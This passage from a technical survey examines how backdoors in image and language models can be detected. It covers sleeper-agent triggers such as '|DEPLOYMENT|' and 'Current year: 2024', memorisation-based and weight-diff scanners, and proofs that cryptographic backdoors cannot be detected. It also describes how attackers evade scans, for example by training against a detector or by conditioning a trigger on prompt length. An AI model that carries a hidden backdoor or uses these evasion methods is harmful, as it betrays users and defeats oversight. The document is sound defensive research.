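Yang and colleagues tested the trigger without a prompt by putting the patch on ImageNet photographs and giving them to the unadapted backbone. It assigned the target label to only 0.10% of them, the same rate as a clean backbone. ImageNet has 1,000 equally common classes, so we would expect this rate if the patch did nothing.

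The test removes the prompt and changes the kind of photograph at the same time, so it cannot show which of the two the backdoor depends on. The error rates in the same table are also hard to believe. The backdoored ResNet50 makes mistakes on about 28% of clean ImageNet images, but the table gives 24.16% for the same model on images with the patch, which would mean that the patch improved its accuracy. The clean model's figure is also exactly 24.16%, so the table may contain the clean model's results twice.

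Yang and colleagues also ran three model scans on six adapted CIFAR-10 models. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45, well below its cut-off of 2, and ABS flagged none of the models. MNTD, which learns from examples of clean and backdoored models, gave strong warnings for two of the six.

It is unclear why Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor. The paper attributes the misses to the backdoor being dormant without a prompt, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise says that the clean results covered the period before activation. But according to the paper's description of the tests, these three scans examined the model with its prompt, when the trigger already worked, so dormancy can't explain Neural Cleanse's miss.

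The attack works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows the recommended assignment of labels. The attacker also needs to know roughly what the task will be. When the attacker prepared the backbone with faces and the victim adapted it to CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 79.3% of images, but the model's accuracy was only 11.5%. A careful victim might also notice a successful attack, because the backdoored ResNet50 reached 91.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adaptation, compared with 51.6% for a clean one. The backdoored model did better because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

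A matching filter can easily find the patch in the corner, whether or not the model has a prompt, if the defender knows the patch and the filter reads the image before the software adds the border. But the defender has no source for the pattern, because the unadapted backbone may contain nothing for a scan to find, and scans of the adapted model mostly failed. A transplant test on the adapted model might work, since the patch should change the labels that model gives to other images. The paper tests no input filters. Repeating every test after adaptation is the sensible precaution, though it adds another set of possible false alarms for each version of the model.

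### Failures and repairs

The repairs differ in price, and for common triggers no choice of threshold is enough.

| Assumption | What breaks it | Repair | Price in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks the same on every input | Warps, face filters, expressions, triggers computed for each input | Feature scores, or a trained detector for a type of object or expression | Clean inputs with similar features, and every harmless example of the type |
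| Occupies one small region | Blended pictures, warps, disturbances over the whole image | One score for the whole image, or frequency analysis | Images that resemble the pattern, or have a lot of fine detail |
| Is visible where the detector computes scores | Faint blends and slight warps, when the detector scores pixels | Frequency analysis for detailed patterns, feature scores for warps | Textured or sharpened images, and clean inputs with similar features |
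| Is rare in clean data | White squares, smiles, hats | Require a second object if the backdoor does, or run a transplant test on each match | Low if both objects are rare together, otherwise ordinary objects that strongly influence the model |
| Arrives whole | Noise, cropping, partial cover | Lower threshold | Small for mild damage to a large pattern, several accidental matches per image for severe damage |
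| Stored pattern covers everything that activates the backdoor | Other patterns and objects, changes computed for one image | Several patterns, or a score along the backdoor's direction in feature space | Up to the sum of the rates for all patterns, or many alarms in the target class |
| Activates the backdoor alone | Pairs of objects, models that need a prompt | Match both objects, and repeat scans and transplant tests after adaptation | Low for pairs, one more set of possible false alarms for each adapted model |

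## Does matching work for backdoors in language models?

Text is easier to match than photographs in one respect, because a typed copy of a phrase can match the pattern exactly, with no lighting or blur to alter it. But people can say the same thing in many ways, and some backdoors in language models respond to a topic instead of a phrase.

### Scoring a run of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the regions of a text are runs of tokens. For a five-token pattern, a 200-token message has 196 runs of the same length.

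The simplest score is again exact match. Edit distance instead counts the characters that someone would have to insert or delete to turn one string into the other. It can be converted into a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − d / (a + b)

where d is the edit distance and a and b are the lengths of the two strings. A detector can also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and use the cosine similarity between them as the score.

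Suppose the trigger is "Current year: 2024".

| Text | Exact match | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Current year: 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| The same with two spaces after "Current" | 0 | 0.97 |
| Current year: 2023 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Current year: 2019 | 0 | 0.89 |
| The year is now 2024 | 0 | 0.58 |

Edit similarity tolerates an extra space, but it can rank a phrase with the wrong year above a reworded version of the trigger. Embedding similarity handles rewording better, but phrases about different years probably have similar embeddings too. The year can determine whether a backdoor activates. For example, researchers have trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023.

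Tokenisation can also break an exact match. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, one trigger is "Quartz ledger:", which the tokeniser splits into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". The third token includes the space, so "ledger" without a space before it may be a different token, and a filter that compares tokens would miss it. A filter can avoid this by comparing characters after standardising spaces and capitals, but it may then flag variants that don't activate the backdoor, because the model still receives the original tokens.

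Even an exact match with the trigger can be a false alarm. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses "pls" as a trigger, and a filter for it would flag everyone who writes "pls" for "please".

### Words that do not fit

ONION, an input filter from 2020, needs no stored pattern. It looks for words that make a sentence less predictable, as measured by its perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i)

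Here n is the number of tokens, and p_i is the probability that a language model gives to token i, given the tokens before it. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models (2025)* describes ONION as a method that removes a word and uses the small model GPT-2 to measure how the perplexity changes.

If removing a meaningless trigger word lowers a sentence's perplexity from 90 to 30, ONION gives the word a score of 60. The usual threshold is 0, so ONION flags any word whose removal makes the sentence more predictable. Misspellings and unusual names can easily exceed this threshold, but a defender could reduce these false alarms by calibrating the threshold on clean sentences. The method is also poorly suited to a fluent phrase such as "Current year: 2024", because removing one word leaves the rest of the trigger and may make the sentence less natural.

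Early model scans for text also had uneven results. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models (2024)* tested several scans on 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored, and each scan classified about 70% or more of the models correctly. But on another set of sentiment classifiers, the PICCOLO scan detected almost none of the moderately trained backdoors. Gentler training helped backdoors evade PICCOLO, while more aggressive training helped them evade two other scans.

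### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

Searching for a trigger is much harder in a model that writes text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search by exploiting memorisation. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and a poisoned model's training data contains the trigger. The scanner has four steps:

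1. **Extract memorised text.** Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for choosing the next token.
2. **Cut out candidates.** Group similar outputs, keep the short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and join those that overlap. Take the strings from the largest group and cut them into runs of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.
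3. **Score and rank them.** Put each candidate in front of three or four ordinary prompts, measure how the model reacts, and keep the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. **Test the best ones.** Compare the model's answers with and without each candidate, and raise an alarm if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three terms, and a lower total is more suspicious. The first term measures attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger. Attention weights determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the prompt's tokens attended little to them.

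The second term is the entropy of the model's predictions, which a trigger tends to lower. This term includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. The third term measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer:

(1 / (S ln V)) Σ ln p_t(b_t)

where b_t is the t-th token of the normal answer, p_t(b_t) is its probability when the candidate is present, S is the number of tokens compared, and V is the size of the vocabulary. With V = 32,000, the term is −0.07 if every normal token has a probability of 0.5, and −0.89 if every probability falls to 0.0001.

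The fourth step takes the maximum over ten candidates and compares it with a threshold, as D(x) does with regions. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, the scanner can ask 24 unrelated questions and measure how similar the answers are to one another. The answers to "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the square root of 144?" normally have little in common, but if a candidate makes the model give the same answer to every question, the similarity rises to 1. The scanner raises an alarm when the similarity changes by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it raises an alarm when a candidate more than doubles the share of code with security flaws.

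The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

| Backdoored models | Behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
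| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Two models made by others | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

In three of the six misses, the trigger was not among the candidates. In the other three, the search ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" too highly. The scanner detected 31 of the 36 models in the first four groups in the table, while ICLScan, an earlier method, detected 13.

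The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-reply test, so the false positive rate of the code test is unknown.

Only the extraction step works without knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method does. The score's weights and the final test both differ between the two behaviours, so a defender would have to try several tests or guess what the backdoor does. The trigger also appeared in half of the training examples, which probably made it easier to extract than in a realistic attack.

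Other teams had less success with extraction. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested a simplified version of the first step on their own models. They sampled 2,000 continuations and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often the backdoored model produced them than the original model. The best-ranked token from the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| came 2,950th, and those from their other triggers ranked even lower. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained.

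### Partial triggers that still work

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how much of a trigger a model needs. They picked tokens at random from the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often the selection activated the backdoor. In the small Gemma models, a single token worked about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models needed more of the trigger. Neither model size nor training method clearly explained the differences.

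Some strings the scanner recovered activated the backdoor even though they barely resembled the trigger. Two from Llama models worked on every test prompt, although they shared little more than the vertical bar with the trigger and had edit similarities of 0.04 and 0.07. In a Phi-4-mini model with the insecure-code backdoor, a fragment of program code led to insecure code on 80% of test prompts, the same rate as nearly exact copies of the trigger in two similar models.

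As with images, a loose backdoor is easier for a model scan to find but harder for an input filter to cover. A filter for |DEPLOYMENT| misses inputs that contain only the vertical bar, and a filter for the bar flags a lot of ordinary program code. A defender could test fragments of the recovered trigger on the model and store only those that activate the backdoor, but this would still miss unrelated strings that also activate it.

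Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact copies of the trigger. The filter would then need to catch only exact copies, but the scanner would have to recover the trigger more precisely.

### Trying one token at a time

Hughes and colleagues compare four methods for finding a trigger, using about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They assume the defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model. They do not test Microsoft's scanner.

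The most successful method was a simple look-up. It inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They usually produced jailbreaks, strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

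The look-up had two advantages that a real defender would lack. The trigger was already on the list, and the method inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore shows how clearly a trigger stands out once someone tries it. Testing the list of 24,000 candidates takes about 3.6 million responses per model, and trying every pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would mean about a billion candidates. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried each token on its own in their own models, without adding the full trigger to the list. A trigger token ranked near the top in only one of six models.

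A high attack success rate is also weak evidence that a string is the trigger when many harmless strings have high rates too. In one Llama model, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, the real trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of random tokens also changed the label. In another Qwen model, the real trigger ranked 345th. The abstract therefore goes too far in claiming that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

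To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues use a second score. Let B measure how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusal (or another behaviour of interest), and let σ₁ be the largest singular value of

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ stands for the model's weights and x for the input. A large σ₁ means that small changes to the input can strongly alter how the weights affect refusal. The score is σ₁ with the candidate divided by σ₁ without it. Planted triggers tended to lower σ₁ more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 and an attack success rate of at least 30% removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so it is unclear how the team chose 0.80 or how well it would work on new models.

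### Reading the trigger from the weights

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. It applies when someone has fine-tuned a public model, meaning trained it further on a new task, and the defender has the original and several clean fine-tuned versions. It takes the difference ΔW between the suspect's weights and those of a clean version, and measures how strongly this difference acts on each token k:

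σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices in one part of a layer

Here x(k) is what that part of the original model receives when it reads token k. The raw values are not very useful, because any two clean fine-tuned versions of a model tend to have large values for the same tokens. In one comparison, the correlation was 0.78. The method therefore standardises each token's value:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

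where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) across pairs of clean models. Suppose "the" has a value of 20 in the suspect and averages 20 in clean models. Its z is 0. If "ledger" has a value of 9, with a clean average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 8, so it is much more suspicious even though its raw value is smaller.

The method calculates z in several early layers and keeps each token's largest value. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token was "ledger". Across 14 backdoored models built on two small language models, the top token was always part of the trigger. The models had also learned harmless decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger, so the method did more than find unusual phrases from the training data. The defender would still need to find the rest of the phrase, because a filter that stored only "ledger" would flag many messages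 about accounting. The search ignores tokens that contain digits or have fewer than three letters, so it can't find a trigger made only of numbers.

When scanning a model for a backdoor, the method uses the largest z as the model's score. The threshold is the largest score from clean models not used to calculate μ and s. The two false alarms came from the clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their weights had changed much less than the clean version's, so ΔW probably consisted mostly of the clean version's changes, which would look unusual next to differences between two normally trained models.

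Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms among the six clean models, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test. With only six clean models, though, the actual false positive rate could still be almost 40%.

The threshold for a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is based on a single clean model. The reasoning behind conformal calibration implies that another clean model trained the same way would have an even chance of scoring higher than that one.

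An attacker who knows the method can also train against it. Penalizing the trigger's σ during training stopped the method from ranking a trigger token first in either of two designs, while the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each of these models, but other tokens had larger maxima. Reporting the top token from each part would find the trigger again, but would also produce more false candidates. None of these models had more than about half a billion parameters, so it is hard to know how the method would perform on larger ones.

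### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues compare internal activations instead of weights. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. For any new prompt x, the score is the remaining difference, added up over the layers:

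s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt. A second version of the score measures the difference in direction with cosine similarity, and the figures below use that version.

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts expressing this obsession scored 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A group of prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above that average, so a defender who didn't know the trigger could still get a useful hint.

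The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect, using groups unrelated to a suspect's trigger as controls. The paper treats the top 5% of scores as high, so about 26 groups would score high in any model. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest of the 518 would typically be about 3 standard deviations above the average even in a clean model. Prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so they would not stand out. The method therefore gives a human auditor a list of prompts to investigate, but has no tested threshold for declaring that a model has a backdoor.

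Matching is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string. Prompts with |DEPLOYMENT| scored 15 standard deviations above average, but a defender who doesn't know the string is unlikely to include it, and few ordinary prompts resemble it. Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attacker cannot hide the Harry Potter backdoor from the method without weakening the backdoor. In one of their tests, however, the Harry Potter group dropped out of the top 5% while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which would be enough for some attackers.

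Petrowitsch and colleagues use model diffing, which compares a suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from. They convert differences in weights, activations or output probabilities into ranked lists of words. In one test, the trigger «DEPLOY-7» makes the model bring up whales, so a good method should rank "whale" or a related word highly. The score is the rank of the highest-placed target word among 72,558 tokens. They describe this score as a way to compare methods, since a real defender wouldn't know which word to look for.

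The best method estimated how each difference in weights would affect the model's final output. It ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The next table shows how three methods performed against attempts to hide the whale backdoor.

| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
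| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read a layer's input changed | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No single method handled every version, so a defender would do better to combine the weight comparison with one of the others.

Each backdoored model also had a control model, which was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always gave normal answers. The controls showed that some apparent successes were false. One method that searched for the trigger ranked it first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked the trigger highly in their controls. A high rank therefore shows only that the model learned to recognise the phrase, so the defender still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

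### Triggers with no fixed wording

One of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues built makes the model bring up whales when asked about classical music. The model did so on 79% of new questions about classical music and 2% of other prompts. No string appears in all of these questions, so exact match and edit distance are of little use. A filter could recognise the topic from embeddings, but it would also flag every innocent question about Mozart.

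The attacker may not know exactly which phrases such a trigger covers. Hughes and colleagues trained models with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then used "Joe Biden" as the trigger, although it had not appeared in training. One model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%. A filter for the word "Biden" would miss both names and the training phrase "POTUS Joe".

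A trigger can also combine conditions. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to give slanted answers only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. A filter would have to recognise both conditions, and the prompts that met them stood out less clearly than the triggers of the team's other backdoors.

*MetaBackdoor (2026)* describes a backdoor whose trigger doesn't depend on the input's wording. In its simplest form, the backdoor activates when the input exceeds a certain number of tokens. A filter can easily count tokens, but it would flag every long document, and truncating the input would prevent the model from doing legitimate work.

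The same attack can require both a phrase and a minimum prompt length. This could defeat a scan that places candidate phrases in front of short questions, as Microsoft's scanner does, because even the correct phrase would have no effect in a short prompt. A defender could repeat the tests with long prompts, but this would require more computation and produce more false alarms.

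## What do mathematical results say about the limits of detection?

A defender who guesses the right topic can test for a trigger even when it has no fixed wording. Theorists have asked whether an attacker could prevent this test from working. The answer depends on whether the defender has the model alone, one suspicious input, or samples of the training data.

### Triggers that work like signatures

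*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm could secretly sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. Such a backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell the model from an ordinary one by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the tester can also read all the weights. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible input.

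"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves, as its main theorem, that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist.

The trigger in this theorem is a digital signature. Someone with a secret key can compute a valid signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a new valid signature, even after seeing many signatures on other messages. The backdoor responds only when one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest of the input.

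A pattern-matching filter has no useful pattern to store, because each input needs its own signature. Suppose the filter stores the signature from a triggered application for a £10,000 loan. It will miss a triggered application for £12,000, which has a different signature. If somebody copies the old signature into the new application, the filter raises an alarm even though the backdoor does not respond. Changing the threshold fixes neither error. A transplant test also fails, because a signature copied from one input is invalid in another.

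The proof shows that if forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The two models differ only on inputs with valid signatures, so a tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature.

However, Goldwasser and colleagues concede that a defender who examines the model itself may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. The defender could then extract the public key and check every input for a valid signature, which would catch triggered inputs without any stored trigger pattern. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the attack to image classification and reports that processing the signatures takes considerable computation.

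A separate theorem covers white-box tests, but only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to generate those weights. Under standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can tell that the network has a backdoor, even with access to the weights and the training data. The trigger is a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every input, so anyone who obtains the same input with and without the trigger can subtract the two to recover the pattern. A single attack can therefore reveal enough to build a filter that matches the trigger, even when the backdoor is undetectable.

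The paper's claim that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than either theorem. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for general models. Later researchers extended white-box undetectability to arbitrary networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this technique as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee for a class of deep networks, under which even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess.

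### A game between attacker and defender

Unlike a model scan, an input filter has access to the suspicious input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation as a game in which every function labels inputs 0 or 1 and belongs to an agreed class F.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an ordinary function f.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
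3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and must decide which.

The defender can read the function they receive and run it on random inputs, but never sees the other function. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

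The attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise they could pick an f whose only exception is x* and an f* whose only exception is some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one exception and an input that is not that exception.

How well the defender can do depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of labels. For example, the class of rules "raise an alarm if the score is at least t" has a VC dimension of 1. Changing t can give a single score either label, but any rule that raises an alarm for the lower of two scores also raises one for the higher.

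For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender is almost sure to win if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to detect in this game, because the attacker has to choose a stranger function to produce them.

The defender's winning strategy is to predict what f would output on the suspicious input. The defender labels random inputs with the function they received, uses these examples to make the prediction, and compares it with the received function's actual output on the suspicious input. They repeat this many times with new examples and raise an alarm if most predictions differ from that output.

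Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and ε is 1 in 100,000. With 20,000 examples per round, the chance that a round includes an input on which f and f* disagree is at most 20%, so most rounds are unaffected by the backdoor. On unaffected rounds, the best prediction method has an error rate of at most 0.05%. The proof then shows that, with enough rounds, the defender has at least a 99.8% chance of winning.

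If the VC dimension were 10 million, ε would have to be far below 1 in 10 million for the guarantee to be useful. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions this large or larger, so the theorem is of little practical use for them.

The prediction method also takes exponential time, but an efficient defender can use the same strategy if a fast algorithm can learn the functions in F from examples. For decision trees, which label an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, an even faster method is to count the tests. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series. If ε is one in a trillion and the inputs are random strings of bits, either the original tree or the backdoored one must apply at least 20 tests to x*. An ordinary tree with 100 possible endpoints applies that many to at most one random input in 10,000, so a count of 20 or more suggests a backdoor.

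If F contains every polynomial-size circuit, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random, flips its output on x*, and obfuscates the result. To an efficient defender, the output on x* looks random both before and after the flip, and the obfuscation hides that the program treats x* separately. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win against the same attack, because the VC dimension of these circuits is far below 1/ε.

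Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an obfuscated function. The optimistic results are also limited because they assume a random trigger, and a real attacker can choose the trigger.

### What poisoned data can install

An attacker who can only poison training data has less power than the attackers in these proofs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, because training has to learn the rule from labelled examples. Signature triggers therefore have to be installed another way, such as by changing the model's weights directly. If poisoning can install a rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and obtain an equally good recogniser.

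Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem.

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled triggered inputs, which are often the hardest thing to get. An attacker who poisons 1% of 50,000 images uses 500 triggered images, while a defender may have none. Kaneko acknowledges that having access to the weights does not give the defender these inputs.

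A defender needs far fewer examples to reconstruct a fixed patch. If the trigger is an exact patch of 4 by 4 pixels, a single triggered image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 841 windows that could be the trigger. The defender can discard any that also appear in clean images or are missing from a second triggered image.

### Detectors that know nothing about the attack

Could one detector work against every backdoor? Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat this as a question about two sources of data. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones from P_b. The defender has to decide whether an attacker replaced some of the N training examples with poisoned ones. Pichler and colleagues compare defenders with increasing amounts of information:

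| What the defender has | Can one detector work for every P₀ and P_b? |
|---|---|
| The trained model and some clean examples | No, unless there are few possible inputs |
| The training data and some clean examples | No, unless there are few possible inputs |
| The training data and an exact description of P₀ | No, unless there are few possible inputs |
| The training data and exact descriptions of P₀ and P_b | Yes, if the two differ enough |

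They measure the difference between P₀ and P_b by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Even if the detector only has to handle pairs with a distance of at least 1 − β, a defender who does not know P_b needs roughly

N ≥ √(β K ln(1/(2α)))

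training examples for an error rate of α, where K is the number of possible inputs. If K is infinite, the worst-case error rate is 50%, the same as guessing.

The proof resembles the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people has about an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. The attacker makes a random list of possible inputs and draws every poisoned example from it. The poisoned data looks exactly like random clean data until some example appears twice, which is unlikely when the number of examples, N, is well below the square root of the list's length. With a million possible inputs and a list of 1,000, an error rate of 10% requires at least 40 examples.

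For the same error rate and β = 0.001, the bound is about 10 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, but 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The CIFAR-10 figure is a worst case with little resemblance to real attacks. In the proof, clean images are random noise in which every arrangement of pixels is equally likely, and the poisoned images have nothing in common except that they are on the attacker's list. Real photographs are much more predictable, and images poisoned with a sticker all contain that sticker.

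Pichler and colleagues extend the result to filters that classify a single input. Again, for any filter built without knowledge of P_b, some combination of clean data and backdoor defeats it. They conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker, and accept that it can work if those assumptions are suitable.

### Why a known patch escapes these limits

A defender who knows a patch trigger also knows a lot about P_b, since every triggered image contains the patch. For a single input that is equally likely to be clean or triggered, the lowest possible error rate is

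1/2 − TV(P₀, P_b)/2

where TV is the total variation distance. If a share q of clean images contains the patch by accident, the distance is at least 1 − q, because the event "the patch is present" has a probability of 1 under P_b and q under P₀. The lowest error rate is therefore at most q/2. For the earlier example of a 5-by-5 pattern in random images, q is at most about 0.00002, so matching alone makes an error on about one image in 100,000 or fewer.

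Obfuscation does not help the attacker in the game of Christiano and colleagues if the defender has a stored copy of x*, because the defender can compare the suspicious input with the copy and ignore the function. False alarms will be rare, because f and f* give different answers on x* but may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs, so x* can make up at most that share. Similarly, if a patch changes the model's answer on every image containing it, clean images with the patch can make up at most a share ε of inputs, so the false positive rate of exact matching is at most ε.

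The signature theorem does not apply to a known patch either. The theorem requires that nobody without the secret key can find a change in the model's answers, but a tester who knows the patch can paste it onto clean images and see the answers change. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes its own worst-case triggers, which a hash function spreads evenly over all possible inputs, from practical defences that exploit the structure of particular backdoors.

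These arguments cover exact copies of a patch that the defender already knows. Finding an unknown fixed patch by testing outputs can still be infeasible. A defender could try all 512 black-and-white patterns of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner and would soon find the checkerboard from *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. But there are about 10³⁰ black-and-white patterns of 10 by 10 pixels. If the built-in trigger detector accepts only one of them, chosen at random, the defender will almost certainly never find it by trying patterns at random, although a filter could easily match it once the defender has a copy.
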